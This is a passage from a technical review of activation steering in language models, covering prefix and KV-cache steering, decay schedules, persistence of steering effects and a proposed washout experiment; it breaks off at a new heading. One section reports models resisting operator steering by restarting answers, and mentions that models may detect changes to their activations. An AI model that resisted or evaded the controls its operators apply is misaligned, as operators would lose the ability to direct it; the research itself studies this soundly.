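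The researchers steered in two ways. One adds a difference-of-means vector at a relative dose of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. The other, COAST, keeps the activation's norm and sets the angle between the activation and the vector to 10°, 30°, 50°, 70° or 90°. The researchers used 50 tuning examples to choose each strength under their 80% capability budget. When they compared durations, they chose the strength again for each one.

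Testing additive doses in tenfold steps can distort a comparison of durations. Suppose the highest dose within the budget is 0.9 for steering throughout and 1.1 for steering only a five-token prefix. The highest tested doses within the budget would then be 0.1 and 1, although the true limits are almost equal.

On HarmBench, steering only a short prefix in OLMo 3 7B gave most of the control that steering throughout achieved, and it preserved more of the MMLU-Pro score. Longer prefixes added a little control but reduced capability more. This pattern generally held for both steering methods across the four models and five tasks, although steering throughout achieved stronger control in some cases. Among the prefixes tested in OLMo 3 7B, one token usually preserved capability best, and five tokens gave more control.

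A higher dose partly made up for a shorter prefix. But raising the dose while steering throughout improved safety only slightly and reduced capability substantially.

Prompting with a written instruction worked well for sentiment, politeness and one of the two answer formats. Steering gave stronger control than prompting on safety and the other format.

Two features of the design favour short prefixes. First, the researchers computed their vectors from activations at the last prompt token. A one-token prefix adds the vector at that position, whereas steering throughout reuses it at hundreds of others, where it may fit less well. Vectors averaged over the tokens of a reply might narrow the gap between the two methods. Second, safety is an easy case for early steering, because a reply that begins as a refusal most naturally continues as one. In one example, the steered model opened with "Sorry"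 and went on to refuse without further steering.

The prefixes described here reuse ordinary vectors, but a short intervention might work better still with vectors trained for it. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Bao and colleagues (2026) train steering vectors for interventions at only a few prompt tokens.

### An effect on the last line of a long answer

The two format tasks are a harder test because the behaviour appears only after the model finishes reasoning. One task required the final answer in a box, made with a mathematical typesetting command, and the other required it in plain text. *One Token Can Be Enough* built each vector from 50 problems by taking the activations at the last prompt token with the format instruction and subtracting those without it. It used another 50 problems to choose the layer and strength, and 400 to measure the result.

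The model could write up to 4,096 tokens. A judge model counted a success only if the reply ended with a separate line in the required format, so a correct phrase in the middle of the reasoning did not count. Steering only the first one or five tokens of the reply still influenced that last line.

The plain-text task gives the stronger evidence. Models often put mathematical answers in a box without being asked, so success on the boxed task may partly reflect this default. The plain-text task requires the model to depart from the default, and steering was more effective than a written instruction on that task.

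This vector is, in effect, the change that a format instruction makes to the activations at the last prompt token, so adding it resembles giving the instruction. It makes sense that the effect of such a dose can last, since a written instruction also comes before the reply and affects its end. But the format of an answer is a single choice, so the result doesn't show that an early dose would keep every paragraph of a long essay polite.

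### How one token can stand in for a prompt

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the values at earlier positions. If someone appends an instruction token p after the last token n, the head has one more value to average. Steering token n can have the same effect on the head if the altered token attracts the combined weight of both,

a_n + a_p

and carries their weighted average value,

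(a_n v_n + a_p v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

where a is an attention weight before scaling and v a value. If the two tokens attract equal attention, the steered token must attract twice its original weight and carry the mean of the two values.

*One Token Can Be Enough* proves that a single steering vector can serve both purposes if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing its value. The match is exact for the query used to construct the vector and for a family of related queries. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that family.

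Steering more tokens does not, in general, bring a model closer to the state that an instruction would produce. Each additional prompt token or steered position can add a constraint that later queries must satisfy, which makes that state harder to match. In OLMo 3 7B, the measured errors tended to grow with longer prompts and with more steered positions.

### Exchanging several weak doses for one strong dose

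Lemma 5 of the same paper gives an exchange rate between strength and number of positions. Suppose the operator adds λr at every position in a set S, where r is the steering vector and λ the dose. The lemma gives the dose β* that would have nearly the same effect on one attention head if added at a single position j from that set:

β* = λ · (sum of the attention weights on S) / (attention weight on j)

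Each steered position changes the head's output by its dose times its share of attention, so the whole set S contributes λ times its total share. A dose β at position j contributes β times the share of j. Setting the two contributions equal gives the formula.

Four equally attended positions, each steered at a dose of 0.1, can be replaced by one of them at a dose of β* = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If attention is unequal, the replacement dose depends on the attention weight of the position that receives it. For example, if two positions steered at dose λ receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, the single dose must be 4λ at the less attended position or about 1.33λ at the more attended one.

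The exchange is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights as they were. But r also changes the keys, and so the weights. For positive doses, the resulting difference between the two outputs is at most

(|c|/4) · [D(λ + β) + u(λ² + β²)]

Here c is the change in attention score from adding r once, D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and u is the size of the change that r makes to a value. If c is zero, the two outputs are identical.

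The squared terms make the guarantee much weaker for large exchanges. In the four-token example, λ² + β² is 0.17. For 128 equally attended tokens at a dose of 0.1, β* is 12.8 and the sum of squares is about 164. The researchers tested an exchange of that size on 100 HarmBench requests, comparing steering at 128 positions with steering at one. Of the single doses they tried, the predicted β* gave the lowest average error in the attention output. This supports using the formula to find the best match, but even the best match may not be close.

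### Why matching a head does not match behaviour

Lemma 5 applies to one head, with the context, layer and query fixed. A model has many heads, and each distributes its attention differently. If half of another head's attention to the same four tokens goes to position j, that head requires a dose of 0.2 there instead of 0.4. The operator can add only one dose at that position, so the dose can be exact for at most one of the two heads.

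The right conversion factor also changes as the reply grows, because each new token has its own query and may attend to the prompt more or less than the token before it.

Steering a generated token also changes the next prediction directly, an effect the lemma leaves out. The added vector stays in that token's residual stream and passes through the later layers to the logits. Steering the last prompt token has this direct effect only on the first token of the reply.

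An exact match might not be desirable, because it could reproduce both the benefits of steering throughout and its damage to capability. The researchers therefore chose the strengths for their behavioural tests by measuring control and capability instead of using β*.

### One edit to the key-value cache

If a brief intervention works through attention, an operator can edit directly what later tokens attend to. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process the prompt, then change the stored key K and value V at the end of the prompt, once, in every layer:

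K′ = K + c_k S_k

V′ = V + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are differences of means. Because c_k and c_v are separate coefficients, the operator can adjust how much attention the position receives independently of what it contributes.

Belitsky and colleagues tried to use cache steering to make small models reason step by step. The prompts in their positive examples contained worked solutions, while those in the negative examples contained only answers. They tested six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. When the models always chose the most probable token, cache steering scored higher than Contrastive Activation Addition in 19 of 24 comparisons. Three of its five losses were on GSM8K. It beat the instruction "Let's think step by step" in 13 of the 24, so it worked about as well as adding that sentence to the prompt.

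The single edit visibly affected the whole reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average length from 156 to 297 tokens, compared with 175 for the written instruction. Vectors built from different reasoning styles also produced replies with different structures. A vector for arguing by analogy produced that structure in 90% of the smallest model's replies, but a vector for a less common annotated style produced that style in only 15%.

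Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering is more stable because the network does not process a stored key or value any further, so the edits don't compound from layer to layer. They can still accumulate in later tokens, which read an altered entry at every layer. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B scored 53.7% on ARC-Challenge. Raising c_v from 1 to 10 moved accuracy by only a few points, with a peak of 55.0% at 6 and a drop below 52% once c_v exceeded 8.

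Cache steering also adds almost no time to generation. Each token took about 10 milliseconds with or without it, and about 15 with activation steering. The study did not test activation steering at a single prompt token, so it is unclear whether the advantage comes from editing the cache or from stopping early.

### Doses at paragraph breaks

Some behaviours recur throughout a reply. Reasoning models, for example, often interrupt a solution with "Wait" and check work that was already correct. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tries to reduce these checks by applying a vector only where a new paragraph is about to begin.

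Vitenko made the vector using two trained models. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs an activation from a description. He took 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to generate an expression of doubt. At each point, he edited the description to predict an ordinary next step instead, and reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited version. He then averaged the differences between the two reconstructions across all the points.

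From the 256th generated token onwards, the method adds this vector at a relative dose of 1 at every paragraph break in the reasoning. These breaks make up only about 3% to 5% of the tokens, so most of the reply receives no direct dose.

On the full GSM8K test, the method shortened replies by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, the figures were 31.3% and 3.1 points. Random vectors of the same size at the same places did not shorten the replies. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, perhaps because hard problems need more of the checks.

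The delay of 256 tokens turns out to matter little. Vitenko tried four starting points on 200 questions, with one reply per question:

| Steering allowed from token | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | −4.0 |
| 256 | 51.5% | +2.5 |
| 512 | 46.9% | −1.0 |
| 1,024 | 44.2% | +1.5 |

All four confidence intervals for accuracy include zero, and the estimates don't improve steadily as steering starts later. The unsteered replies averaged 3,856 tokens, so even the longest delay left most of the reasoning open to steering. The table provides no evidence that steering has to start late.

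Strength had a clearer effect. On 400 other mathematics questions, halving the dose reduced the saving only from 32.2% to 29.8% and cut the estimated accuracy loss from 3.1 points to 1.6.

Vitenko also tried to avoid suppressing useful checks. He trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict whether the next check would turn a wrong answer into a right one. It ranked a useful case above another case 84% of the time. When it predicted a useful check, the method did not steer at that paragraph break or the next three. A control version skipped the same share of breaks at random. The classifier version saved fewer tokens than the control (20.1% against 29.5%) and was no more accurate. A signal that predicts where steering would do harm may therefore still be too weak to improve a schedule.

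### Stronger doses at visually critical tokens

Varying the dose with the content of the reply worked better in a test with images. Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the picture affects each token by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. The picture made almost no difference for most tokens, and a small share, typically words for visible things, accounted for much of the total effect.

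The first experiment compared two schedules on a fixed reply. One applied the same dose throughout. The other used human labels to give object words, whether correct or hallucinated, a larger dose than the rest. The uniform dose changed the probabilities of many background words that needed no correction, while the labelled schedule mainly affected the words about the picture.

Since such labels don't exist while a model is writing, their method uses the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the picture. It converts the divergence into a number g between 0 and 1 and sets

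α = α_min + (α_max − α_min) · g

With limits of 0.2 and 1, for example, a token with g = 0.1 gets a dose of 0.28 and one with g = 0.9 gets 0.92. Background tokens are therefore still steered, but less strongly. An optional smoothing step blends each dose with the previous one, so part of a peak carries over to the next tokens.

The ablation compares a fixed dose with the adaptive one, using the same vectors for both. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of picture descriptions with at least one invented object, and coverage is the share of objects in the picture that the model mentions.

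| | LLaVA-1.5-7B: hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B: coverage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Fixed dose | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Adaptive dose | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

The fixed dose made both models mention fewer real objects, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. The adaptive dose reduced hallucinations further and restored mentions of real objects to about their original level. This is good evidence for varying the dose by token, but the two schedules may also differ in average dose, and the adaptive one has an additional cap based on the model's confidence. A fixed dose with the same average would be a fairer comparison. The method also needs two runs of the model per token, which increased the time from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

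### When an early dose is enough

An early dose is most likely to be enough when the operator could state the whole requirement before the reply begins, such as refusing a request, reasoning in steps or writing the answer in a certain format. The first words of the reply may determine whether the rest meets the requirement, or the altered prompt token may act like an instruction that later tokens can attend to.

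A later dose is easier to justify when the need for it depends on text the model hasn't written yet. The operator can't know in advance which paragraph will begin with an unnecessary check or which word will name an object. The effect of an early dose also may not last. For example, one reply began with the Italian "Due" but continued in English.

Even so, neither of the two studies with later doses tested its own vector at the last prompt token alone. A prompting result suggests that this comparison would be worthwhile. On GSM8K, Vitenko's instruction to solve problems concisely cut token use by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. That is about three quarters of the reduction from repeated steering, even though the instruction was given only before the reply.

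Few of the experiments used replies long enough to show when an early effect runs out:

| Study | Where it steered | Length of replies |
|---|---|---|
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* | Prompt, reply or both | At most 32 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every token, at varying doses | About 107 tokens on average in the timing test |
| Belitsky and colleagues | One position in the cache | 225 to 329 tokens on average, depending on the model |
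| *One Token Can Be Enough* | One token, five tokens or throughout | Up to 512 tokens for safety and tone, and 4,096 for mathematics |
| Vitenko | Paragraph breaks | 3,848 tokens on average on MATH-500, with a limit of 32,768 |

The study with the longest replies repeated its dose dozens of times per answer. In the table, only the format tasks test whether an early dose still affects the end of a long answer, and they check a single line. For a property that has to hold throughout, such as politeness, an operator should score the beginning and end of long replies separately before relying on steering only a short prefix.

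## What persists after steering stops, and how models recover while it continues

After an operator sets the steering coefficient to zero, three things can carry the effect forward:

- **The key-value cache.** It still holds the altered keys and values of steered tokens.
- **The text.** Whatever the model wrote under steering stays in the context, and models tend to continue in the manner of what they have already written.
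- **The later layers.** Layers above the steered one may have turned the vector into a change of their own, such as a switch to a different task, which would survive even if the vector disappeared.

The third carrier operates while the model processes a single token. Once the model moves to the next token, whatever the later layers computed from the steering vector can affect the rest of the reply only through the cache or the text.

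### Altered entries in the cache

Vitenko held the text fixed to isolate the effect of the cache. He took 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) that Qwen3-1.7B had written while his vector steered it at every paragraph break. He ran each answer through the model twice, once with steering and once without, and compared the probability of every token.

The edit changed the probability of the token directly after a steered break by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and the median probability ratio for those tokens was 1.00. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of them and above 10 for only 30.

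In this experiment, the cache carried almost none of the steering effect. But Vitenko steers about 70% of the way through the model, so his edits change cached entries only in the last quarter of the layers. Later tokens may also need little of the information stored at a paragraph break.

A cached edit had a large effect when later tokens depended on the edited information. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activation of the token that records this bit so that it represented the opposite value, while the printed token stayed the same. They then checked whether the model applied the next move to the printed state or the edited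 one.

The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases in the first version of the task and 91% in the second, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state rather than a fixed answer. The effect travelled through attention. Blocking one attention link, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect in the first version, and blocking four links removed about 69% in the second.

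The edit also lasted. When the model wrote its own trace in the second version, it stayed on the edited branch in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. The cache must have carried the effect to the first of these states, because the printed text was still unchanged. After that, the text could carry the effect further, because it now included a state that agreed with the edit.

### Text written under steering

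Vitenko's comparison of a steering vector with a word ban suggests that changing the text can produce much of the vector's effect without editing the activations. The ban prevents the model from opening a paragraph with words such as "Wait" or "But", at the same places where the vector acts. On 400 mathematics questions, the ban shortened answers by 24.8% and the vector by 32.2%, so changing one word at the start of a paragraph achieved about three quarters of the vector's reduction. The match is imperfect, since in one example the model got around the ban by continuing its checks in Chinese.

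Fine-tuning on steered text can also pass the effect to an unsteered model. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct answer that a steered copy had given to each of 6,268 questions. The resulting model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 new questions without a steering vector, and its accuracy fell by 0.85 percentage points. Training on the shortest correct unsteered answers reduced token use by only 0.2%.

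### Changes that later layers have made their own

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the later layers convert a steering vector into something self-sustaining. They used function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of attention heads that help a model perform a task from examples. If a prompt pairs ten English words with the wrong Spanish translations, for example, adding the function vector for translation at the last prompt token makes the model more likely to translate the next word correctly.

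The test adds the vector v at one layer and subtracts it at a later one. The subtraction removes v but leaves R, which is everything the layers in between added to the residual stream in response to v. Any effect that survives the subtraction must come from R.

Shih and colleagues ran this test on 14 vectors that worked, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama-3.1-8B, across four word tasks. Subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest layer at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. By those depths, unrelated vectors of matched size also affected the answer after the same treatment, so the late survival is weak evidence that the model had formed a new representation of the task.

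The model's own activations did no better when inserted at a single layer. In one task per model, the researchers replaced the activation at the last token of the scrambled prompt with the one from the correct prompt. Replacing it at every remaining layer made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Replacing it at only one layer produced less than 2% of that gain, probably because later layers still attended to the scrambled examples at earlier positions.

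These vectors were also extremely large, 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and scrambled prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect when the researchers scaled them down to that typical length. A milder vector for tone or honesty might behave differently.

The result is compatible with lasting effects from one steered token, because prefix steering never subtracts the vector and so changes that token's cached keys and values in every later layer.

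### A cached signal against a long opposing context

A cached signal competes with everything that enters the context after it. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that takes guidance written as a short description, such as "worried and uncertain", converts it into extra keys and values, and adds them to the cache at selected layers. The description never appears in the visible text.

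The researchers filled the context with 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 tokens of earlier assistant replies in an opposing style. The model then continued one of 204 conversations, and a judge model rated how well it kept to the target style from 1 to 10. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, memory inception lost less of its effect than the other methods as the opposing text grew. The gap was clearest for the two styles that were hardest to elicit from the model, dismissive and anxious. With a written instruction, the score for the anxious style fell from 5.59 at 8,000 tokens to 4.88 at 24,000. Memory inception kept more of both styles, but the judge rated its replies lower for overall quality.

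Llama-3.1-8B shows a different pattern. Averaging the published scores over all six styles gives:

| Method | 8,000 opposing tokens | 24,000 opposing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Written instruction | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Memory inception | 6.8 | 6.8 |

No method faded, and the written instruction worked best. Memory inception's advantage therefore depends on the model.

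The bank stays attached throughout the experiment, so the experiment does not measure what remains after steering stops. Memory inception also protects the bank from dilution in long contexts. It compares the average relevance of the bank with the average relevance of the context, so if the two are equal, the bank receives half of the attention at that site, whatever the context length. An edit left over from ordinary steering lacks this protection. In ordinary attention, one altered entry alongside T equally relevant entries receives 1/(T + 1) of the attention, which is about 0.012% with 8,000 other tokens and 0.004% with 24,000.

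### A washout experiment for steering

The lasting effect of a one-token dose is still partly unexplained. *One Token Can Be Enough* suggests that it could persist through the altered representations in the cache or through the text they help to shape. Its behavioural tests block neither route, so a successful result could come from either. For refusals, which tend to continue once begun, the text may be enough. The cache more plausibly explains a lasting effect on the format of a final answer, since the reasoning between the steered token and the answer may look the same with and without steering. Vitenko's near-zero result does not rule this out, because he steered different positions with a different kind of vector.

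Crossover trials face a similar problem, because the first treatment may still affect the result of the second. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) distinguishes direct carryover, such as a drug that is still active, from indirect carryover through changes in the participant. In the paper's example, people who take Ozempic begin to exercise more and keep doing so after the drug has worn off, so a washout period long enough to clear the drug may not remove the indirect carryover.

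After steering stops, its effects can persist through altered cache entries, which resemble direct carryover, and through text generated under steering, which resembles a habit. Waiting removes neither, so the experimenter has to remove each deliberately. Cached entries do not decay, although their share of attention falls over time.

To do so, the experimenter steers a prefix, stops, and lets the model write up to a chosen cut-off, then generates an unsteered reply of the same length to the same prompt. That gives four starting points:

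| | Steered text | Unsteered text |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered cache** | Keep everything as it is | Feed in the unsteered reply while applying the vector at the same positions |
| **Clean cache** | Run the prompt and the steered text through the model without the vector | Keep the unsteered reply and its cache |

The model continues from all four combinations without steering, and a judge scores only the new text. Suppose the target behaviour appears in 10% of continuations with neither the altered cache nor the steered text, 15% with only the altered cache, 50% with only the steered text and 70% with both. The cache alone then adds 5 percentage points and the text alone adds 40. The other 15 points appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because the altered cache entries make the model more likely to follow the steered text. Repeating the measurement at greater distances from the cut-off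 would give the half-life needed to set a decay schedule.

Vitenko's rerun compares the two conditions in the left column, although he measured the probabilities of existing tokens instead of generating new text. The condition with an altered cache and unsteered text would show whether the cache alone is sufficient. It needs a control with a random vector of the same size, since any edit could disturb the continuation.

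This design also avoids a problem that Ho and Min describe in crossover trials, where nobody can observe how a participant would have responded in the second period without having taken part in the first. A language model can restart from an identical saved state, so every prompt can go through all four conditions without carryover between them.

### Restarts during steering

A model can also return to its original task while the vector is still acting on every token. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* calls this endogenous steering resistance. The researchers asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to organise a closet, and steered them towards an unrelated concept. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features. The researchers calibrated each vector so that first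 attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100.

In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the vector still had some influence.

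Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt scored higher than the first. The four smaller models improved this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate, 3.6% of 278 answers, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

The judge counted a restart only if the response explicitly mentioned it. The researchers tried to measure unmentioned recoveries with a second judge, but its scores were too high. A human gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers that the second judge had scored 8 or above. The 3.8% therefore covers only explicit corrections, and the true recovery rate could be higher.

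Recovery also depended on the dose. In a separate sweep of ten strengths, successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, where they occurred in 1.0% of answers. A weak vector gives the model nothing to correct, and a very strong one leaves it unable to write a coherent correction. The exact peak is uncertain because each strength had only about 226 answers, so 1.0% is about two successful restarts.

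### What triggers a restart

The model might restart because it detects the vector, or just because its own irrelevant text is in the context. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as the start of its own reply. This is the condition with steered text and a clean cache.

The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under continued steering, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the vector makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

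The result also shows that steered text does not always prolong the effect of steering. A polite opening gives the model nothing to correct, but a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability is such an obvious mistake that it can help end the effect.

A further experiment asked why the model stays on topic after a restart, although the vector is still active. The model might simply be continuing its own recent, relevant text. Using 447 successful recoveries, the researchers compared three kinds of text written under the same steering:

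| Text that the judge scored | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| A steered answer with no prefix | 8.7 |
| A steered continuation of a relevant, unsteered prefix | 30.4 |
| The text that followed the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The relevant prefix produced about half the improvement that followed a real correction. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction may be especially helpful context, or that the act of correcting may engage other mechanisms in the model.

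Selection could explain some of the difference. The 447 recoveries were included because their later attempts scored well, while the continuations of the relevant prefix were not selected by score. Resampling the text from just after each correction would give a fairer comparison.

Some evidence suggests that internal features contribute to these restarts. The researchers identified 26 features that distinguish matching answers from mismatched ones, and suppressing them lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Suppressing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%, which was within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. About half of the 26 features were more active in relevant text than in irrelevant text, so they are not a simple mistake detector.

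Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations. This might help a model resist steering, but the test with the unsteered copy shows that a restart does not require such detection.

This resistance may be a nuisance to an operator who wants steering to work. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. A system prompt that tells a model to stay on topic could therefore weaken a vector that the operator added on purpose. However, the study used only irrelevant concepts and did not test whether models also resist vectors for honesty or safety, which are less likely to produce an obvious mistake.

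### Comparison with drug tolerance

Endogenous steering resistance differs from drug tolerance, in which repeated exposure reduces a patient's response and a higher dose is needed for the same effect. The resistance occurs within a single answer, after one continuous exposure. It leaves the weights unchanged, so a new conversation starts with the same sensitivity to the vector unless the operator carries over the old text or cache.

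A closer counterpart to tolerance would be a vector that works less well each time it acts within the same answer. Vitenko looked for this in 120 questions by applying a vector at every paragraph break and counting the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt:

| Position in the answer | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th paragraph | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| 6th to 10th | 41.8% | 0.4% |
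| 21st to 30th | 41.6% | 0.5% |
| 31st to 50th | 46.8% | 0.0% |

The vector worked as well in the last group as in the first. But the dose removed nearly all expressions of doubt, so the test could not detect a moderate loss of sensitivity. If the EC50 had doubled but the dose was still far above it, the steered column would have looked much the same. A dose that removes only half the expressions of doubt would be a more sensitive test.

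Harm from repeated doses can also build up. Vitenko cites Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that edits at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. He applied his own vector only at paragraph breaks and found no increase in repetition as the answers went on.

A lasting change in how a model responds requires training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction and then steered it again. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted its answer more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise.

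## Decay schedules and tapering

An operator can limit steering by stopping it after a few tokens or by gradually lowering the coefficient as the reply grows. The second method resembles tapering a drug, but a doctor tapers a drug so that its effect disappears gradually, while an operator usually wants the target behaviour to continue after the steering fades and lowers the coefficient only to reduce the damage.

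### Total dose and half-life

*One Token Can Be Enough* compares four schedules that depend only on a token's position. In the table, t = 0 is the last prompt token and α₀ is the starting coefficient. The total dose is the sum of the coefficients at all tokens.

| Schedule | Coefficient α(t) | Total dose | Total when α₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for T tokens | α₀ | α₀T | 200 for T = 200 |
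| Cut-off after k tokens | α₀ while t < k, then 0 | α₀k | 5 for k = 5 |
| Linear decay to zero at token K | α₀(1 − t/K) while t < K, then 0 | α₀(K + 1)/2 | 10.5 for K = 20 |
| Exponential decay with time constant τ | α₀e^(−t/τ) | α₀/(1 − e^(−1/τ)) | 10.5 for τ = 10 |

A steering coefficient that decays exponentially has a fixed half-life of τ ln 2, which is 6.9 tokens when τ = 10. A coefficient that decays linearly from 1 to zero at token 20 takes 10 tokens to reach 0.5 and only 5 more to reach 0.25. The operator sets the coefficient, but its effect on the text can fade faster or more slowly than the coefficient does.

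In these examples, the linear schedule delivers more in its first ten tokens (7.75 units) than the exponential one (6.6 units), even though exponential decay sounds more front-loaded. The exponential schedule still has 1.4 units left to deliver when the linear one stops.

### Why equal totals can have different effects

The response at a single token is not proportional to the dose. In the earlier example, the log-odds of the target behaviour start at −6 and rise by 2 for each unit of the coefficient. A dose of 4 at one token gives the behaviour an 88% probability at that token. Doses of 1 at four tokens have the same total, but each gives a probability of only 1.8%, so the chance that the behaviour appears at at least one of the four is about 7%.

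A dose at the first token can influence the whole reply through the cache and the words that follow, whereas the same dose applied ten tokens before the end can influence only those ten.

Damage also adds up differently from the target effect. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the added prediction loss at small doses grows with the square of the coefficient, so the direct damage depends on the sum of the squared doses. The following schedules all have a total dose of 10.5:

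| Schedule | Sum of squared doses |
|---|---|
| 0.0525 at each of 200 tokens | 0.55 |
| Exponential decay, τ = 10 | 5.5 |
| Linear decay, K = 20 | 7.2 |
| 10.5 at one token | 110 |

By this measure, the schedule that spreads the dose most thinly does the least harm, but it may be too weak at every token to produce the behaviour. The quadratic law overstates the loss at a coefficient of 10.5, though in the earlier three-token example the exact losses put the schedules in the same order.

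### Prefixes and decays on OLMo 3 7B

*One Token Can Be Enough* provides the most direct comparison of schedules. It tested one- and five-token prefixes, constant steering, linear decay and exponential decay on OLMo 3 7B, using the same five tasks as in its tests of duration. It also tested two adaptive rules. Dynamic Activation Composition sets the coefficient based on the change in the model's predictions, and ACT sets it using a probe.

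No schedule was best on both control and capability. The one-token prefix generally preserved more capability. Constant steering, the decays and the adaptive rules achieved higher control than the prefixes in several settings, but none consistently improved both measures. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that one decay is better than the other, or that fading steering out is better than stopping it after a prefix.

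The exponential schedule in this test also decayed very slowly, with a time constant of 128 tokens (a half-life of 89). Over a 512-token reply, the limit for the safety and tone tasks, its total dose is 126 times the starting dose, compared with 512 times for constant steering and 5 times for the longer prefix. On short replies it is close to constant steering. In a 60-token refusal, for example, its total dose is 48 times the starting dose, or 80% of what constant steering would deliver. The paper gives no horizon K for the linear schedule, so that schedule's total dose is unknown.

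A decay over five or ten tokens would be a closer comparison to a short prefix, and would show whether the prefix works well because it ends abruptly or just because it is short.

### A fast decay on mathematics problems

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested a much faster decay to get two base models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to solve mathematics problems step by step without worked examples in the prompt. The steering vector was a single feature from a sparse autoencoder. Under constant steering, the smaller model wrote "Since Since Since" with a coefficient of 600, and with 200 it kept some accuracy but still did poorly.

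Xie's schedule follows a power law:

α(t) = α₀ / (1 + ωt)^k

where ω sets how soon the decay begins and k how steep it is. With a starting coefficient of 400 and ω = 0.5, mild decay (k = 1 or 2) gave worse accuracy. The best score on GSM8K came with k = 3, and the best on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, with k = 4.

The exponent changes the schedule more than it might seem to:

| Exponent k | Coefficient at t = 1 | At t = 10 | At t = 100 | Total dose, in multiples of α₀ |
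|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267 | 67 | 7.8 | 10.6 over 300 tokens, and still growing |
| 2 | 178 | 11 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 119 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 79 | 0.3 | 0.00006 | 1.3 |

With k = 3, the first position receives 62% of the total dose, and with k = 4 it receives 76%. The successful schedules therefore apply most of the dose at the first position, followed by a short tail. Steering only the first position at the same strength would show whether the tail contributes anything.

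The accuracy figures suggest that the main effect was on the first word. For Gemma-2-9B, Xie reports:

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Starting the answer with the word "to" | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Decaying vector | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.7% | 80.6% |

In the smaller model, adding the single word "Since" at the start gave 18.4% on GSM8K, nearly the same as the vector's 18.9%. These scores are lenient because they count a correct number anywhere in the output. The headline results are also the best scores from the sweep over k, so Xie seems to have chosen the exponent and tested it on the same questions.

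For instructions such as writing only in lowercase, Xie followed earlier work and kept the coefficient constant. The study therefore supports fast decay for starting a line of reasoning, but it did not test decay for a property that every sentence must have.

### Early steps in image generators

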